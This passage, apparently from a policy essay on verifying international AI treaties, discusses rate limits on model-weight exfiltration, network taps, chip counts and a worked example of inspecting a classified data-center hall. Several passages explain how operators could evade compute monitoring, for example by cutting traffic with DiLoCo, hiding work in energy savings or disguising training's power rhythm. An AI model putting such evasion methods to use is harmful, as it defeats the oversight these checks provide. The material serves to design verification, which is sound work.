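Checking 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of finding a false one if one in 1,000 is false, but only a 0.3 percent chance if one in a million is.

Exit monitoring changes most in the move from missiles to AI, because a rocket motor has to leave by road while a trained model can leave through an optical fiber. At 100 gigabits a second, a typical connection speed at the edge of a data center, a terabyte of model weights would take 80 seconds to transfer. The simplest defense is to limit how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, the same transfer would take more than 11 days. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's security measures already include such limits, to make its models harder to steal.

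Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a similar limit on traffic between computers inside a data center, to allow inference but prevent large-scale training. They used two computers with two A100 chips each. Training sent one to three gigabytes a second between the computers, while text inference averaged about ten kilobytes a second. They then tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which each computer trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. This cut total traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still have taken 28 hours to send at a limit of one megabyte a second. But the monitoring software ran on the computers under inspection, so inspectors would need a way to stop the company from altering it.

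Cankaya and colleagues' hashes would come from a device at the data center's outer network connection. The device would copy the traffic, hash it and remove places where someone could hide a message, such as unused fields and small variations in timing. A passive splitter on the inspectors' line would let the company confirm that the inspectors received only hashes. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, two groups have built prototypes of the physical taps, but the full device is still a design. The device would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not stop the work. The company would also have to store the original data for as long as the agreement required, and an archive of everything that entered or left a classified system would be an obvious target for spies.

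Counting chips is the closest equivalent to the tape-measure checks inspectors made under START. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. A chip count reveals fairly little about a company's methods, but it is also weaker evidence of compliance than a missile count was. START limited missiles, so counting them helped check compliance directly. A chip count shows how much computing a site could do at most, but not what it has done. Several sites with a few thousand chips each could also train one model together, so inspectors would have to total the chips in all the closed halls in a country.

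### A data center with one closed hall

Suppose a company runs a data center called Calder Point. Halls 1, 2 and 3 serve ordinary customers. Hall 4 runs classified AI for the Defense Department, and foreign inspectors may not enter it. Every declared rack is an Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 chips. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts each rack's power use at 190 to 230 kilowatts.

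Inspectors can learn a good deal about Hall 4 from outside:

| Evidence | What they find | What it suggests about Hall 4 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Nvidia shipped 300 racks to the site; inspectors count 276 in Halls 1 to 3 | It has the other 24 racks, or 1,728 chips | Chips that the company bought under another name |
| Deliveries | Gate logs show 24 rack-sized crates going in and none coming out | The racks are still there | Single chips that someone carried in a bag |
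| Power | The hall's supply peaks at 4.6 megawatts | It can run 20 to 24 racks at full load | Spare racks that are switched off; other types of chip |
| Cooling | 110 liters of water a second leave the hall 10°C warmer than they entered | It gives off about 4.6 megawatts of heat, so it has no large hidden power supply | What the chips are doing |

The cooling check works because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Warming a liter of water by 1°C takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so 110 liters per second warmed by 10°C carries away 110 × 4.2 × 10, or about 4,600 kilowatts. If the water carried away 6,000 kilowatts, the inspectors would look for another source of power, such as a second cable or a generator.

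The inspectors now know from the chip count that Hall 4 could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about a week, even if its chips were no faster than H100s, and they are much faster. The count therefore can't rule out a violation, so the inspectors have to find out how the company is using the hall.

Power readings are poor evidence of this because the energy cost of an operation varies so much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured costs from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule on an A100 chip, depending mainly on the number format. A cheat can do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. Two things limit how much the cheat can hide. The total energy must still look like that of honest work, and the hidden work must fit into the time that the declared work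 leaves free. If the declared work uses a share h of the machine's capacity, their measurements give these limits:

- Energy: hidden work ≤ h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26
- Time: hidden work ≤ (1 − h) × 2

A declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 units of energy, and a hidden one uses at least 0.51. The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses when idle, and the 2 is there because hidden work can use a number format that runs twice as fast. The two limits meet when h is about 0.42. At that point, the hidden work could be 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared format.

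That upper limit is a worst case that real schedules may never reach. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity. With much more access, including the right to re-run the declared work under the same conditions, inspectors could reduce the upper limit to 5.9 percent.

The next table applies these shares to Hall 4, again assuming its chips are no faster than H100s. It compares the draft treaty's limit with a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 American executive order temporarily required companies to report training runs.

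| Share of Hall 4 doing hidden training | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 7 days | 1.9 years |
| 41 percent | 16 days | 4.5 years |
| 5.9 percent | 115 days | 31 years |

Even with the best access, power readings could not rule out a breach of the stricter limit within four months, though they would be much more useful under the looser one. These times are too long because the real chips are faster and because the 5.9 percent figure assumes that inspectors can confirm the declared work, which the company could not let them do in Hall 4.

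Inspectors could also look for training by measuring power use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute and then exchange results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter on the whole facility detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise they found varied the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still revealed 87 percent of the runs. In small trials, disguises of this kind nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model in some cases and more than tripled it in others.

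This check would be fairly strong if the company declares that Hall 4 only runs finished models. It would be less useful if the Defense Department also trains small, permitted models there, because inspectors can't tell a model's size from the rhythm. Some innocent work, such as processing requests in large batches, may also have a similar rhythm. The readings would also show foreign inspectors when the hall's military users were busy. A sealed meter that reported only alarms would protect that information, but both countries would have to trust it.

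Inspectors could not tell from outside the hall which model was running, what its users asked it or whether it was doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues accept that power, heat and network readings from outside a data center give only "some clues". They would add some combination of tamper-proof cameras, security features in the chips and on-site inspectors to provide reasonable assurance.

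How much doubt to accept is partly a political choice. War on the Rocks compares AI limits with the nuclear test ban talks, in which the number of inspections each government proposed reflected how much uncertainty it would tolerate. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Governments could treat Hall 4 the same way by exempting classified computing, but that would leave out some of the work that rivals most want to limit.

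### Why separate the halls early

Because the 24 classified racks are in Hall 4, the inspectors can examine the other 276, or 92 percent of the site, under rules that mainly protect trade secrets. If the classified racks stood among the others, staff would have to cover equipment in every aisle, the power meters would measure military and commercial work together, and the Defense Department might object to an inspector entering any of the halls. The government and Hercules built a two-mile fence at Magna for a similar reason.

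Hall 4 needs its own door, power supply, cooling loop and network. These are fairly cheap to include while the hall is being designed. To add them once it is running, the company would have to shut down equipment that its customers rely on, and the government would probably have to approve the site's security again.

With a separate hall, a company could keep Halls 1 to 3 compliant and do banned training in Hall 4, where it knows no inspector will go. Mixing the classified racks with the others would still let it hide that work, and would make the work harder to measure because nobody outside could tell how much power the classified racks used.

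Limiting the size of closed halls would be a better answer, but whether this works depends on the treaty. If a closed hall must be too small to reach 10²⁴ operations in a year, it can hold about 32 H100 chips. That is probably too few for a useful military service, so the objection is very strong against a treaty this strict. A limit of 10²⁶ would allow about 3,200 chips, which makes the objection fairly weak. Scher and colleagues' draft would require a country to switch off chips if inspectors could not get enough assurance about their use, and the chips in Hall 4 would be obvious candidates.

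### Preparing before there is a treaty

The Defense Department began preparing contractors for START about a year before the two countries signed it. AI firms would need longer, because much of the verification equipment doesn't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that inspectors could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if governments made a serious effort. If that work began only when a treaty was signed, compliance might go largely unchecked for the treaty's first few years.

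An AI readiness program could start with what any treaty would probably need, such as accurate chip registers, separate power meters and a list of who owns each secret. It could also run trials with volunteers. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* suggests a demonstration at a site that only runs finished models as the first step. A commercial hall would be the best place, since a mistake there would not expose classified data.

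DTIRP's experience also suggests putting one agency in charge of each contract. Its rules make every defense customer at a plant responsible but don't name a lead agency. This problem could be worse at an AI firm, because one model might reach the Navy through a cloud company and the Army through another contractor's product. Each contract could name an office that decides what inspectors may see and can answer at any hour. If several customers share Hall 4, they would still need one office for the whole hall, perhaps the one that approved it for classified work.

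Consent could be harder to arrange at an AI firm than at a chemical plant. At Calder Point, one company might own the building, another the chips and a third the model. If any of them could refuse consent, the government might need a warrant, and an operator can delete job records much faster than a judge can issue a warrant. A meter that runs for years also needs different terms from a four-day visit. The contracts should specify who may read the meter's data, how long they may keep the data and who can switch the meter off.

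Firms have a reason to negotiate these terms before they depend on military sales. An agency could try to make advance consent to AI inspections a condition of its contracts, unless Congress extended the contract protections it passed for chemical inspections to cover AI inspections too.

Mock inspections at AI firms would be more informative than the early chemical trials if the organizers hid violations for the inspectors to find. AI researchers already test their methods this way. Gargiulo and Kulp, for example, recorded 680 samples of training disguised as inference. At Calder Point, one team could hide training runs in a commercial hall while another tried to find them. The teams would need to repeat this many times, because inspectors who found all of 20 hidden runs might still miss up to 14 percent of such runs in the long term (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

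### Would this be premature, or teach firms to hide?

Nobody knows what an AI treaty would ban, or whether there will be one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. A procedure that staff rehearse in 2027 could be useless by 2029. Good inspectors would also be expensive. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

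This is a good reason not to train a large inspectorate now or fill data centers with today's meters, but a much weaker objection to separate power supplies, chip registers and clear contracts, which would remain useful if the treaty's limits changed. Early trials would also help negotiators avoid promising checks that don't work, as the British practice inspections did for the chemical treaty.

The worry about concealment is harder to answer. Much of DTIRP's advice is about what to keep from inspectors. An AI firm that learned how inspectors detect training would also learn what to disguise. For example, Kimpson and colleagues write that inspectors could keep a list of harmless rhythms in power use to ignore, but an operator who knew the list could make its training imitate one of them.

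A determined cheat could discover many of these tricks without help, since researchers publish them. An honest firm is more likely to need the program, because it has to protect its customer's secrets and still answer the inspectors' questions. The program could require a firm to offer substitute evidence for everything it conceals from inspectors, and let people outside the company and the Defense Department judge whether that evidence is convincing. These reviewers could publish how often hidden training escaped detection without explaining how it was hidden. If only the firm and its military customer saw the results, outsiders couldn't know whether the staff had practiced showing compliance or hiding violations.
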